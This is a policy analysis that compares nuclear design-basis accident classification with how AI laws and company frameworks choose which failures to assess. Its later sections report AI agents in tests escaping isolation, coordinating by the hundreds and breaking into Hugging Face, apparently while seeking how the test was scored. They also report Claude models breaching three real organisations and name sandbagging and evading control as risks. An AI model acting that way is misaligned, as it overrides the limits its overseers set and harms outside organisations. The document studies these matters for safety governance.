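Miller and colleagues criticise the phrase "beyond design basis" as vague and often misunderstood. It covers both binding requirements and accidents that no rule addresses, and it wrongly suggests that none of them affects the design. The NRC's July 2026 licensing proposal would define "beyond design basis event" in the regulations, which could reduce the confusion.

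The stronger complaint is that people pay less attention to events labelled "beyond design basis". The weak follow-up to the plant examinations and the limited inspection of voluntary measures support this. NRC inspections in 2011 also found shortcomings in plants' readiness for extreme events, although according to Scientific American, the agency said that the reactors had remained safe and that owners had corrected the shortcomings or scheduled the work. None of this proves that the label caused the neglect. Regulators seldom see such events, so they might have paid them little attention under any name.

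The usual reply is that a regulator cannot require protection against everything, and that money and attention spent on remote accidents cannot go to more likely ones. In 2007, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards used this reasoning against a proposal that would have made analysts study in detail accidents with very small radiation doses. It feared that the work could "detract attention" from accidents that mattered more. Likewise, the NRC later found that some of the changes it had required after Three Mile Island brought no substantial safety benefit, and withdrew them.

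Three Mile Island supports both sides. Small leaks were on the list of design basis accidents, but regulators neglected them while they focused on a much rarer break.

The risk of dilution depends on what the regulator requires. A full design basis analysis for every combination of failures would never end, and much of the work would be wasted. Portable pumps and generators cost far less and can help after a flood, a fire or an accident that nobody has analyzed. But owners have to store them where they will survive and train people to use them, and the 2019 rule is weakest on storage and drills.

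## Can a probability threshold decide which events count?

The "credible" accidents of the early 1960s had no number attached to them. In 1967, Reginald Farmer, a safety specialist at the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, argued that no sharp line separates credible accidents from incredible ones. In *Siting Criteria: A New Approach*, he proposed that analysts estimate how often each of a whole range of accidents would happen and how much radioactive iodine it would release, and compare the results with a limit line:

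F × C^1.5 = constant

Farmer's line sets how often an accident is permitted according to the size of its release. If a plant may release 1,000 curies once in 10,000 years, it may release 10,000 curies only once in about 316,000 years. A rule that kept frequency times release constant would allow the larger release once in 100,000 years. Farmer made his line steeper to give extra protection against large accidents. With such a line, a designer has to consider how much an accident would release, as well as how rare it is, before dismissing it.

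Canadian regulators used two steps instead of a curve. They separated a plant's process systems, which produce power, from its safety systems, which shut the reactor down, cool it or contain a release. They called a serious failure of a process system a "single failure" if the safety systems worked, and a "dual failure" if a safety system was also out of action. The table shows the limits in use by 1972.

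| | Highest permitted frequency | Dose limit for the most exposed person |
|---|---|---|
| Single failure | Once in 3 years | 0.5 rem |
| Dual failure | Once in 3,000 years | 25 rem |

Operators had to show by testing that each safety system was unavailable no more than one-thousandth of the time, or about nine hours a year. Multiplying one process failure every 3 years by 1/1,000 gives one dual failure every 3,000 years. Operators can estimate both inputs from a plant's own records, while dual failures are too rare to estimate that way. But the multiplication is valid only if the process failure doesn't also disable the safety system.

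### Event sequences and dose targets

American regulators returned to Farmer's idea when developers began to propose reactors that did not fit the *Standard Review Plan*. In 2007, the NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* outlined a frequency-consequence curve for future plants. The curve's allowable doses came from existing limits, and the matching frequencies were based on international guidance and engineering judgment. The NRC published the study as research, not as a staff position.

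The industry later developed a working method, known as the Licensing Modernization Project, and NEI published it as *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019). The NRC endorsed it in 2020 for reactors that aren't cooled by water.

The method applies to whole event sequences. An analyst uses a probabilistic risk assessment to find the sequences and groups similar ones into families. Each family's mean frequency places it in one of three bands. The analyst also calculates the family's dose at the site boundary and compares it with a target.

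| Band | Mean frequency per plant-year | Dose target over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | At least 1 in 100 | 1 rem at the rare end, less for events expected more than once in 10 years |
| Design basis event | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | Rises from 1 rem to 25 rem as events get rarer |
| Beyond design basis event | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 million | Rises from 25 rem to 750 rem |

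Designers use the targets to judge which sequences matter most. The targets are not meant as acceptable doses, since 750 rem could easily be fatal. If the uncertainty in a sequence's frequency extends across a boundary, the analyst must consider the sequence in both bands. Limits also apply to the plant's total risk, because many sequences could each meet their target and together still pose too much risk.

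The term "design basis event" is narrower here than in the NRC's traditional usage, since it leaves out anticipated occurrences. A design basis accident is something different again, and the designer derives it in three steps:

1. The designer finds the safety functions, such as removing decay heat, that the plant needs to keep design basis events within the dose target.
2. For each function, the designer chooses equipment that can perform it during all of those events, and classifies that equipment as safety-related.
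3. The analyst takes each design basis event, assumes that only the safety-related equipment works, and repeats the calculation with pessimistic assumptions. The dose must stay below 25 rem.

For example, a design basis event might begin with a blocked coolant channel, after which an ordinary pump keeps the reactor cool. In the corresponding design basis accident, that pump is unavailable. The accident may be far rarer than once in 10,000 years, because it includes the loss of equipment that would probably have worked. The method uses probability to choose the starting point, then assumes the equipment is lost in order to test the design, rather than to predict what will happen.

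Part 53, in force since April 2026, adopts the main elements of this method. Applicants must evaluate event sequences systematically and also analyze design basis accidents assuming that only safety-related equipment works. The rule also defines a middle class of equipment that is not safety-related but still matters to safety. The numerical bands and dose targets remain in guidance. The NRC had not issued any licence under Part 53 when it published its licensing proposal in July 2026, so nobody knows how well the approach will work in a full review.

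### The July 2026 definitions

Most American applicants still use the older Parts 50 and 52. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations. Section 5(h) of the order calls for "determinate and data-backed thresholds", where feasible, so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks".

The NRC concluded that it should start by defining its terms. The regulations already define "design basis event" in Section 50.49, but only for proving that electrical equipment can survive accident conditions. The July 2026 proposal would add general definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to Section 50.2. Applicants have been taking their events from the *Standard Review Plan*, which the NRC says can be a poor guide for newer water-cooled designs and for other types of reactor. Applicants may be unsure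 which equipment to classify as safety-related, or may analyze events that are unrealistic for their plant.

The NRC at first considered adding station blackout and failure to shut down to the design basis category. It decided against this because its separate rules had dealt with both adequately without requiring the strictest equipment standards. A defined "beyond design basis" category would let the NRC treat other rare events the same way.

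The numbers are in draft guide DG-1454, which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards describes in its July letter. An analyst estimates how often each initiating event would occur and categorizes the event by the upper 95% bound of that estimate, which the true frequency has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

| Upper bound per reactor-year | Category | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Design basis event | Traditional pessimistic methods, to show what the safety-related equipment can do |
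| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | Beyond design basis event | Realistic conditions and best-estimate methods, with an evaluation of the main uncertainties |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Not credible | None, unless another regulation requires it |

For an event in the middle band, the analyst may also count on ordinary equipment if the initiating event would not disable it. The applicant must show that the plant has adequate defence in depth and sufficient safety margins, and must address cliff-edge effects. Events that a regulation names, such as station blackout, get this treatment whatever their frequency. The guide also includes qualitative criteria for dismissing an event as not credible.

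The definitions would be mandatory for anyone who applies under Part 50 or 52 at least 180 days after the rule takes effect. Existing plants and current applicants could adopt them voluntarily. The thresholds are in guidance, so they would not be binding, and an applicant could justify different ones without asking for an exemption. This fits the "optionality" that NRC chairman Ho Nieh described to reporters, according to POWER, but it makes the thresholds less definite than the executive order might suggest.

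Some required analyses would not depend on the thresholds. The NRC would keep the dose calculation that assumes major core damage, which it generally counts among the design basis events. It would also keep its existing methods for natural hazards, which it cites as examples of data-backed thresholds. Those methods use very different frequencies. The NRC's design earthquake starts from shaking expected once in 10,000 years, while its design tornado has a wind speed expected once in 10 million years.

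Nuclear News reports that the comment period ended on 31 August 2026. Neither the rule nor the guide appears to be final as of early October.

### Which number to compare with the line

An event's estimated frequency is a range, and the event's category can depend on which point in the range the analyst uses. Analysts often describe the range with a median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below, and an *error factor*, which Idaho National Laboratory defines as the 95th percentile divided by the median.

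Take an event with a median frequency of 2 in 100,000 per reactor-year and an error factor of 10. Its upper 95% bound is:

2 in 100,000 × 10 = 2 in 10,000

This is above the line at 1 in 10,000, so the event belongs in the design basis. The mean gives a different answer. For a lognormal distribution, the usual shape for such estimates, the mean is:

mean = median × exp(s² / 2), where s = ln(error factor) / 1.645

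With an error factor of 10, s is 1.40 and the mean is about 2.7 times the median, or 5.3 in 100,000, so the event is outside the design basis if judged by its mean. It is also outside if the analyst is more certain about the frequency, because an error factor of 3 with the same median gives an upper bound of only 6 in 100,000.

| Estimate for the same median | Frequency per reactor-year | Category under DG-1454's upper line |
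|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, error factor 10 | 20 in 100,000 | Design basis |
| Mean, error factor 10 | 5.3 in 100,000 | Would be beyond design basis |
| Upper bound, error factor 3 | 6 in 100,000 | Beyond design basis |

Using the upper bound is a sensible precaution because applicants who know little about a new component have to treat its failure more seriously. But it also rewards applicants for giving a narrow uncertainty range, even an unjustified one. Some experts in the NRC's pipe-break study gave ranges that were too narrow, and an applicant would have a financial reason to do the same, since a narrower range could mean the plant needs less safety-related equipment. Reviewers would therefore have to check the error factor as carefully as the median.

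### Splitting an event

Suppose a leak from any of four identical valves is a design basis event, with an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If the analyst lists a leak from each valve separately, and the uncertainty is the same for all four, each leak has an upper bound of 0.75 in 10,000. All four then fall outside the design basis, although the plant is just as likely to have a leak as before.

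The split events would still need a realistic analysis as beyond design basis events. Splitting does more harm at the lower threshold, where an event with an upper bound of 3 in 1,000,000 would become four events that need no analysis.

The NRC says the draft guide describes acceptable ways to identify, group and quantify initiating events so that they end up in the right categories. Grouping prevents the problem only if the analyst adds up the frequencies of similar events before comparing the total with the threshold, and then analyzes the worst event in the group. A reviewer also has to decide which events are similar enough to group, because that can't be determined by calculating frequencies.

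Whether a pipe break falls inside the design basis can depend on how analysts group events. For a break wider than 7 inches in a boiling-water reactor, Idaho National Laboratory gives a median frequency of 2.2 per million reactor-years and a 95th percentile of 20. The design basis threshold is 100 per million, so such a break would fall outside the design basis if it had its own entry. Small breaks are frequent enough to fall inside. If an analyst put all breaks in one group, the whole group would fall inside, and a break of the largest pipe would be its bounding case. Splitting the group would not remove large breaks from a water-cooled plant's safety analysis, because the existing rule on emergency cooling requires an analysis of them anyway. A new type of reactor may have no such rule.

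Small changes can add up in a similar way after a plant is built. Another part of the July proposal would let owners use calculated risk to decide whether a change needs the NRC's approval. The committee reports that each change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million per reactor-year to the frequency of core damage, and the cumulative frequency would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. Under those limits alone, the owner of a plant that started at 1 in 100,000 could make about 180 such changes. The proposal also requires owners to keep adequate defence in depth and safety margins, which would probably stop them much sooner.

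### What the advisory committee objected to

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the thresholds overall, calling the approach viable and saying that the numbers bring "welcome analytical discipline". It also supported reducing excessive conservatism where the NRC could justify doing so, but warned that removing prescriptive requirements could introduce new vulnerabilities.

One of the committee's concerns was that the bands depend only on frequency. It suggested adding limits on consequences within each band, as the Licensing Modernization Project does. With frequency alone, an applicant would have to analyze an event with an upper-bound frequency of 2 in a million that would give a person at the site boundary 1 rem, but could ignore one with an upper bound of 0.8 in a million that would give that person 500 rem. The second event carries 200 times as much risk (frequency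 multiplied by dose). Farmer proposed his curve to avoid this kind of result.

The committee also found that the new definitions conflict with existing ones. "Design basis event" would mean one thing in Part 50 and another in the Licensing Modernization Project, even though developers who use the project's method generally apply under Part 50 or 52. The draft guide sorts initiating events, while the project sorts event sequences, and their lower cut-offs differ. "Design basis accident" would remain undefined in Part 50. The committee feared that if a rule used only one of the terms, readers would not know what distinction the NRC intended, and it suggested more guidance.

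The NRC chose to categorize initiating events rather than sequences because sorting by sequence usually takes a full risk assessment or something similar, which it did not want to add to Part 50's requirements. Using initiating events also makes the categories less sensitive to errors, because nobody has to estimate how reliable the emergency equipment is before deciding what to analyze. But the most dangerous accidents often begin with common events, as a station blackout can begin with a storm. Under the draft guide, such combinations of failures count as beyond design basis events only when a regulation names them.

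The committee objected most strongly to the draft guide's claim that a plant that complies with Part 50 or 52 inherently has adequate defence in depth. It agreed that this is true of large water-cooled reactors, for which the NRC wrote the rules. But the rules on station blackout and failure to shut down came from experience with those reactors. A reactor with an unfamiliar coolant, passive cooling and combined control and protection systems could comply with both rules and still have a weakness that neither covers. Developers who use the Licensing Modernization Project must assess defence in depth separately. The committee thought other advanced reactor applicants appeared to need such an assessment too, and asked the staff to say when compliance is enough.

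Finally, the committee asked the staff to clarify a section that limits when an analyst may include an independent failure of an ordinary system in an initiating event. If a pump trips once in 100 years and its backup fails one time in 1,000, an analyst without such limits could define the initiating event as the loss of both, calculate a frequency of once in 100,000 years, and move the event out of the design basis.

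### The case for thresholds

Supporters of a probability threshold can point out that the present lists are inconsistent. The NRC treats a ruptured steam generator tube as a postulated accident, while the designers of the UK EPR class it as a more frequent incident. British practice has long attached numbers to such classes, so a critic can at least identify a wrong estimate. A critic has much less to examine when an engineer judges an accident "not credible".

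A threshold could also add events to the design basis. If the designers of a molten salt reactor found an accident that could happen once in 1,000 years, they would have to include it, even if no earlier reactor had anything comparable.

The NRC acknowledges that adopting the new definitions could remove some events from consideration, if no regulation names them and their frequency is low enough. It regards this as a benefit, because its staff and the applicant could spend their time on more likely accidents. The fast-start tests that wore out diesel generators are an example of what the NRC wants to avoid.

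### What the numbers can't sort

The main difficulty with a probability threshold is that analysts can apply it only to events someone has thought of. Leaving an event off the analyst's list has the same effect as assigning it a frequency of zero. A precise threshold of 1 in 1,000,000 may falsely suggest that the list of events above it is complete.

Even for events on the list, there is too little operating data to show that they are rare enough to exclude. If an event has never happened in T reactor-years, the upper 95% bound on its frequency from that record alone is about 3/T per reactor-year. Analysts would need 30,000 reactor-years without the event to put it below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and 3 million to put it below 1 in 1,000,000. All the world's power reactors together have run for only about 20,000 reactor-years, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 in 10,000. On this evidence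 alone, regulators would have to keep an accident in the design basis even if it had never happened anywhere.

Analysts must therefore use other evidence, including failure rates of individual parts, physical models and expert opinion. This can work well for a valve that thousands of factories use, but less well for a new kind of fuel or a component that will spend decades in hot salt. Estimates have differed even for pipes, which engineers know well. WASH-1400's middle estimate for a large break was on the 1 in 10,000 line, while the NRC's later panel put the probability of a similar break far below it.

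Common-cause failures make sequence frequencies particularly unreliable. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 10 years and has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all three sources about 4 times in 100,000 years. If one in ten generator failures has a cause that disables both, such as bad fuel, this happens about 23 times in 100,000 years. Under the Licensing Modernization Project, that assumption would move the sequence from beyond the design basis into it. Sorting by initiating event avoids the calculation but leaves the shared weakness unexamined, unless another requirement covers it.

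These objections are much stronger against the lower threshold than the upper one. If an analyst wrongly puts an event just below 1 in 10,000, the applicant must still study it with realistic methods and look for cliff-edge effects. An event wrongly put below 1 in 1,000,000 may get no analysis at all, and frequencies that low are the hardest to support with data. For large water-cooled reactors, rules written after past accidents would still require some of the most important analyses. New designs have fewer such rules and less operating experience, so they depend more on the thresholds being right.

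## Which AI failures do laws and company frameworks cover now?

AI developers have no equivalent of the NRC's standard list of accidents, with its pessimistic assumptions and numerical limits, but they do have shorter lists of failures to assess. The main ones are in a European code of practice, three American state laws, and frameworks that the companies write for themselves. All are aimed at *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

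### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose most advanced models pose "systemic risk". A voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, a company must assess four risks for each of these models:

- The model enables an attack or accident involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.
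- People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model (loss of control).
- The model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure.
- The model enables someone to manipulate large populations or important decision-makers.

The drafters chose these four risks after considering the types of harm a model could cause, the capabilities that could lead to it, and international practice. The Code sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. A risk counts as systemic if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on the model.

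The company must also search for other systemic risks, using past incidents, near misses and information about similar models. The Code's examples include major accidents, harm to public mental health, damage to democratic processes and the concentration of power. This search is similar to the one for initiating events that the NRC recommends for new reactors. But the company decides which of the risks it finds are systemic, how many scenarios to write for each risk, and how detailed to make them. Two companies could therefore test the same risk against very different scenarios.

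Before releasing a model, the company must show that every identified risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, it must define tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also add a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model, its capabilities later improve, or someone gets around its safeguards. These duties are stricter than anything in the American state laws, but the company writes the tiers itself, whereas a reactor owner can't choose the limit on cladding temperature.

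Two other provisions come closer to nuclear practice. The company must state which attackers its security measures are meant to stop, much as the NRC does in a design basis threat, but here the company chooses the attackers. It may also skip some checks, such as independent testing, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and raise no materially different scenario. This bounding argument can fail if the benchmarks don't measure whatever makes the new model dangerous.

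### One definition in three states

California's law, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" by its size and its cause. The risk must be that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
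- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The second item probably does not cover a cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model through each step, because a human is overseeing the model. The EU Code would cover this attack, because its definition of cyber risk includes making attacks easier for people.

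The law doesn't explain how legislators chose the three causes. In its findings, they name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the main concerns, and say that the law should follow the frontier of research without burdening smaller companies. Politics also shaped the law, which followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a broader bill, SB 1047. In its analysis *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls the new bill "very light-touch" and lists changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, made assessments of internal use non-public, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

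Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, assess models against them and reduce the risks. The committee notes that the law prescribes no particular standard for these disclosures. A developer can therefore comply with a weak approach, as long as it describes that approach and follows it.

New York and Illinois adopted the same definition of catastrophic risk. New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto the state's bill or replace all of its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise was the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of California's text but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical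 safety incident, instead of California's 15 days.

Illinois also chose 72 hours. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls, but the law does not require the auditor to check whether the company has considered the right scenarios.

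Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state model. This makes compliance easier for companies that operate in several states, but it also means that the other two states' definitions also omit any failure missing from California's.

### How OpenAI chooses what to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The economic figure is at least a hundred times California's financial threshold.

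Unlike most lists of this kind, OpenAI's has a published selection rule. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* gives five criteria that a capability must meet: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet all five can become "Research Categories", for which OpenAI develops threat models and tests. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, these include long-range autonomy (working independently for long periods), deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks.

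A requirement to meet every criterion is simple to apply, but it can exclude a danger for the wrong reason. Researchers may be unable to measure a capability because they have not yet designed a good test for it, but that does not make it less dangerous. Engineers would make the same mistake if they left an accident out of a nuclear plant's design basis because they had no computer model of it. The Research Categories partly answer this objection, since OpenAI keeps studying what it has left out, but these categories carry fewer obligations.

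The 2025 revision also removed persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked in the first version of the framework. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by other means, including its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but argues that OpenAI should still track the risk and should at least have made persuasion a Research Category.

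OpenAI has since written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California's law and the EU Code. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed manipulation under its own criteria, but had to cover it again because it is on the EU's list.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also start from dangerous capabilities and connect them to safeguards. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. The two companies thus reached opposite conclusions about the same risk, much as British and American regulators have classified the same pipe break differently.

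The table compares the main lists. OpenAI's column describes the 2025 version, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

| | EU Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named failures | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; manipulation | Help with the same four kinds of weapon; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; evasion of control | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
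| How they were chosen | Drafters' judgment, based on types and sources of harm; companies must search for more | Legislators' judgment, with no stated rule | Five criteria, all of which must be met |
| Minimum severity | Significant impact on the EU market, with no number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
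| What the developer must show | Each risk is acceptable under the company's own criteria, with a safety margin | It has published a framework and follows it | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk once a model reaches a threshold |

### Slow harm and several models at once

The state laws count only harm from a single incident. If copies of a model committed 2,000 separate frauds over a year, each costing a company $1 million, the total would be $2 billion, but each fraud would be far below the threshold. An earlier draft of California's bill covered "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. That wording would probably have included a coordinated series of frauds. Legislators later lowered the draft's threshold of 100 victims but narrowed the kind of event that counts. A court might still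 treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, because the law does not define "incident".

Some harm has no clear incident, such as when many people gradually come to rely on a model that gives them subtly distorted information. OpenAI's criteria would exclude such harm unless it were irreversible. The EU Code covers it better because its list of risks includes manipulation and the company must consider effects on mental health and democracy. However, the company may still conclude that an effect is not systemic.

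There are good reasons to leave slow harm out of a law about catastrophes. A developer can test whether a model helps with a weapon, but would struggle to show in advance how the model will affect public opinion over ten years. Other laws may also suit such effects better. These reasons justify addressing slow harm separately, but they don't show that anyone has done so.

The lists also include little about models acting together. California's definition refers to "a frontier model", which fits many copies of one model but fits less well when models from different companies interact and no single one contributes much to the harm. The EU Code mentions collusion, poor coordination and conflict between models, but as possible sources of risk for the company to consider, not as scenarios that every company must analyze.

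### When two safeguards fail

None of these documents contains a single-failure criterion, so a developer does not have to show that its other safeguards are enough if the most important one fails.

The EU Code partly covers safeguard failures. A company must test its safeguards against people trying to defeat them. It must also compare the risk with the safeguards in place to the risk from the model when testers draw out its full capabilities. The second risk is similar to the unmitigated dose in the NRC's siting proposal, because it shows how much depends on the safeguards. But the company does not have to study the cases in between, where only some safeguards fail. For example, an outage might disable the software that monitors a model while an error in the network settings gives the model access to the internet. Even if each safeguard looks adequate on its own, the company might not have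 analyzed what happens when both fail.

Capabilities can combine in a similar way. A model that is good at hacking is more dangerous if it can work unsupervised for days than if it stops after a few minutes. Under its framework, OpenAI tracks hacking ability but only researches long-range autonomy, which led to a dispute. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that safety experts accused OpenAI in February of omitting required safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" cyber rating. OpenAI replied that it had to add those safeguards only when a model had a High cyber rating "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which this model had not demonstrated.

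The reply may be a fair reading of the text, and it is sensible to require more when two dangers occur together. But such a rule works only if the company can tell when both dangers are present, and OpenAI had listed long-range autonomy among the capabilities it was still developing tests for.

### Failures during internal use and testing

A reactor designer has to analyze accidents during refuelling and shutdown as well as at full power. The comparable conditions for an AI model are internal use and testing, which laws and company frameworks cover unevenly.

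California's law requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential. Developers must publish a transparency report only when they make a model available to others, and giving it to another organisation mainly for evaluation does not count. New York and Illinois have similar provisions.

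The EU Code applies throughout a model's life, including development, but companies may use lighter tests until the full risk assessment, which is not due until shortly before release. The Code's testing rules are mostly about getting accurate results. Testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because refusals may hide what a model can do. That is sound advice for measuring capability, but it makes the test more hazardous. The Code tells companies to consider the model's security when they give testers this access. Its testing rules do not specifically call for a scenario in which the test harms somebody outside the company.

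OpenAI's framework similarly divides models by capability. A model rated High needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while a model rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI defines the Critical rating for cybersecurity by what a model can do without human help, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. This division assumes that a model below Critical can do little harm while still in development.

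### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with *agents*, models that can use software tools and carry out long tasks. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

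OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the test environment would keep the agents away from outside systems and that the agents would work separately. The second assumption is like counting two emergency generators as independent when they stand in the same basement. A developer that expects 1,200 separate agents may prepare for many small failures but not for hundreds of agents pursuing one plan.

The lists covered the type of failure reasonably well. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of California's three causes, and the EU's description of loss of control probably fits too. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity, but its framework was weaker on the circumstances of the failure. In September, the company named a different model, Astra, as its first to reach Critical, so the models in the July test presumably had a lower rating and did not trigger the rule on development. Fortune reported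 that the agents worked independently for days, which seems to meet the condition of long-range autonomy that OpenAI had relied on in February.

The incident was probably too small to fall under California's law. The published accounts describe no deaths or injuries and no damage close to $1 billion. Three of the law's four types of "critical safety incident" require actual harm: bodily injury after someone gains access to a model's *weights* (the numbers that determine its behaviour), injury after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth type is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except during a test designed to provoke deception. The July test was about hacking, so that exception might not have applied. Whether the incident fell under the fourth type would then depend on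 whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or only gone beyond the limits it set.

The EU Code has a much lower threshold. A company must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody was hurt. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. If the Code applied to these unreleased models, OpenAI's initial report was due by 25 July.

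OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the incident made its work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent at every stage of training. It has since tightened the isolation and network access of its research systems and the permissions it gives to models, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run of this type, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

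Better isolation mainly prevents similar incidents. Rewriting the Preparedness Framework could matter more in the long run, because a new list of risks could make OpenAI look for different kinds of incidents. The original preparedness team will not do the rewriting. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI dissolved that team in July, which the company described as streamlining.

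### Anthropic's three breached organisations

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports three victims and incidents dating back to April.

The failed assumption here was that a test of hacking skills would reach only its intended targets. This case is harder to match to the lists than the OpenAI case. A model that attacks what its instructions appear to permit has not obviously evaded anyone's control, and the cause is closer to human error. California's item on unsupervised cyberattacks could still apply, since it does not depend on why the model attacked, but the damage again appears to have been far below the law's threshold. Under the EU Code, an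 attack on a real organisation could be a serious cybersecurity breach whatever the model's instructions were.

The gap between April and July shows a limit of reporting deadlines. In Europe and all three states, the reporting period starts when the developer learns of an incident or has good reason to believe one has happened. If the developer doesn't notice a breach, the period doesn't start, so even a five-day rule depends on how well the company monitors its own tests.

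The thresholds matter because small incidents can be warnings. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 did no serious harm, but the accident at Three Mile Island later began the same way. Most of California's reporting categories would not cover an event like that. The EU Code does better because near misses can oblige a company to reconsider its framework or update its report on a model. California's legislators may reasonably have wanted to spare the state many trivial reports, but they could have kept the information by requiring only a short form for harmless breaches.

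Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These steps were prudent, but while evaluations are stopped, a company knows less about the danger it is trying to contain, because it uses them to find out which capability threshold a model has reached.

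## How could a bounding set of AI failure scenarios be chosen?

Few researchers have explicitly proposed design basis accidents for AI. The clearest proposal is a single paragraph in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* by Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two specialists in safety-critical systems. They start from the scenarios that AI developers already study, such as help with biological weapons. These illustrate what could go wrong, but a few examples don't show that a system can cope with the infinite number of other possible situations. They therefore suggest choosing justified worst cases, as nuclear engineers do. They would add an equivalent of the design basis threat for attackers, and plan separately for recovery from anything worse.

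Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that anyone could list enough cases, because an AI application can go wrong in so many ways. Engineers can analyze an autopilot because they know the aircraft, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what its customers will connect it to. Much of the analysis would therefore fall to the companies that build applications. They also want developers to study representative cases as well as the worst ones, since a minor harm can become intolerable when a system repeats it on a vast scale.

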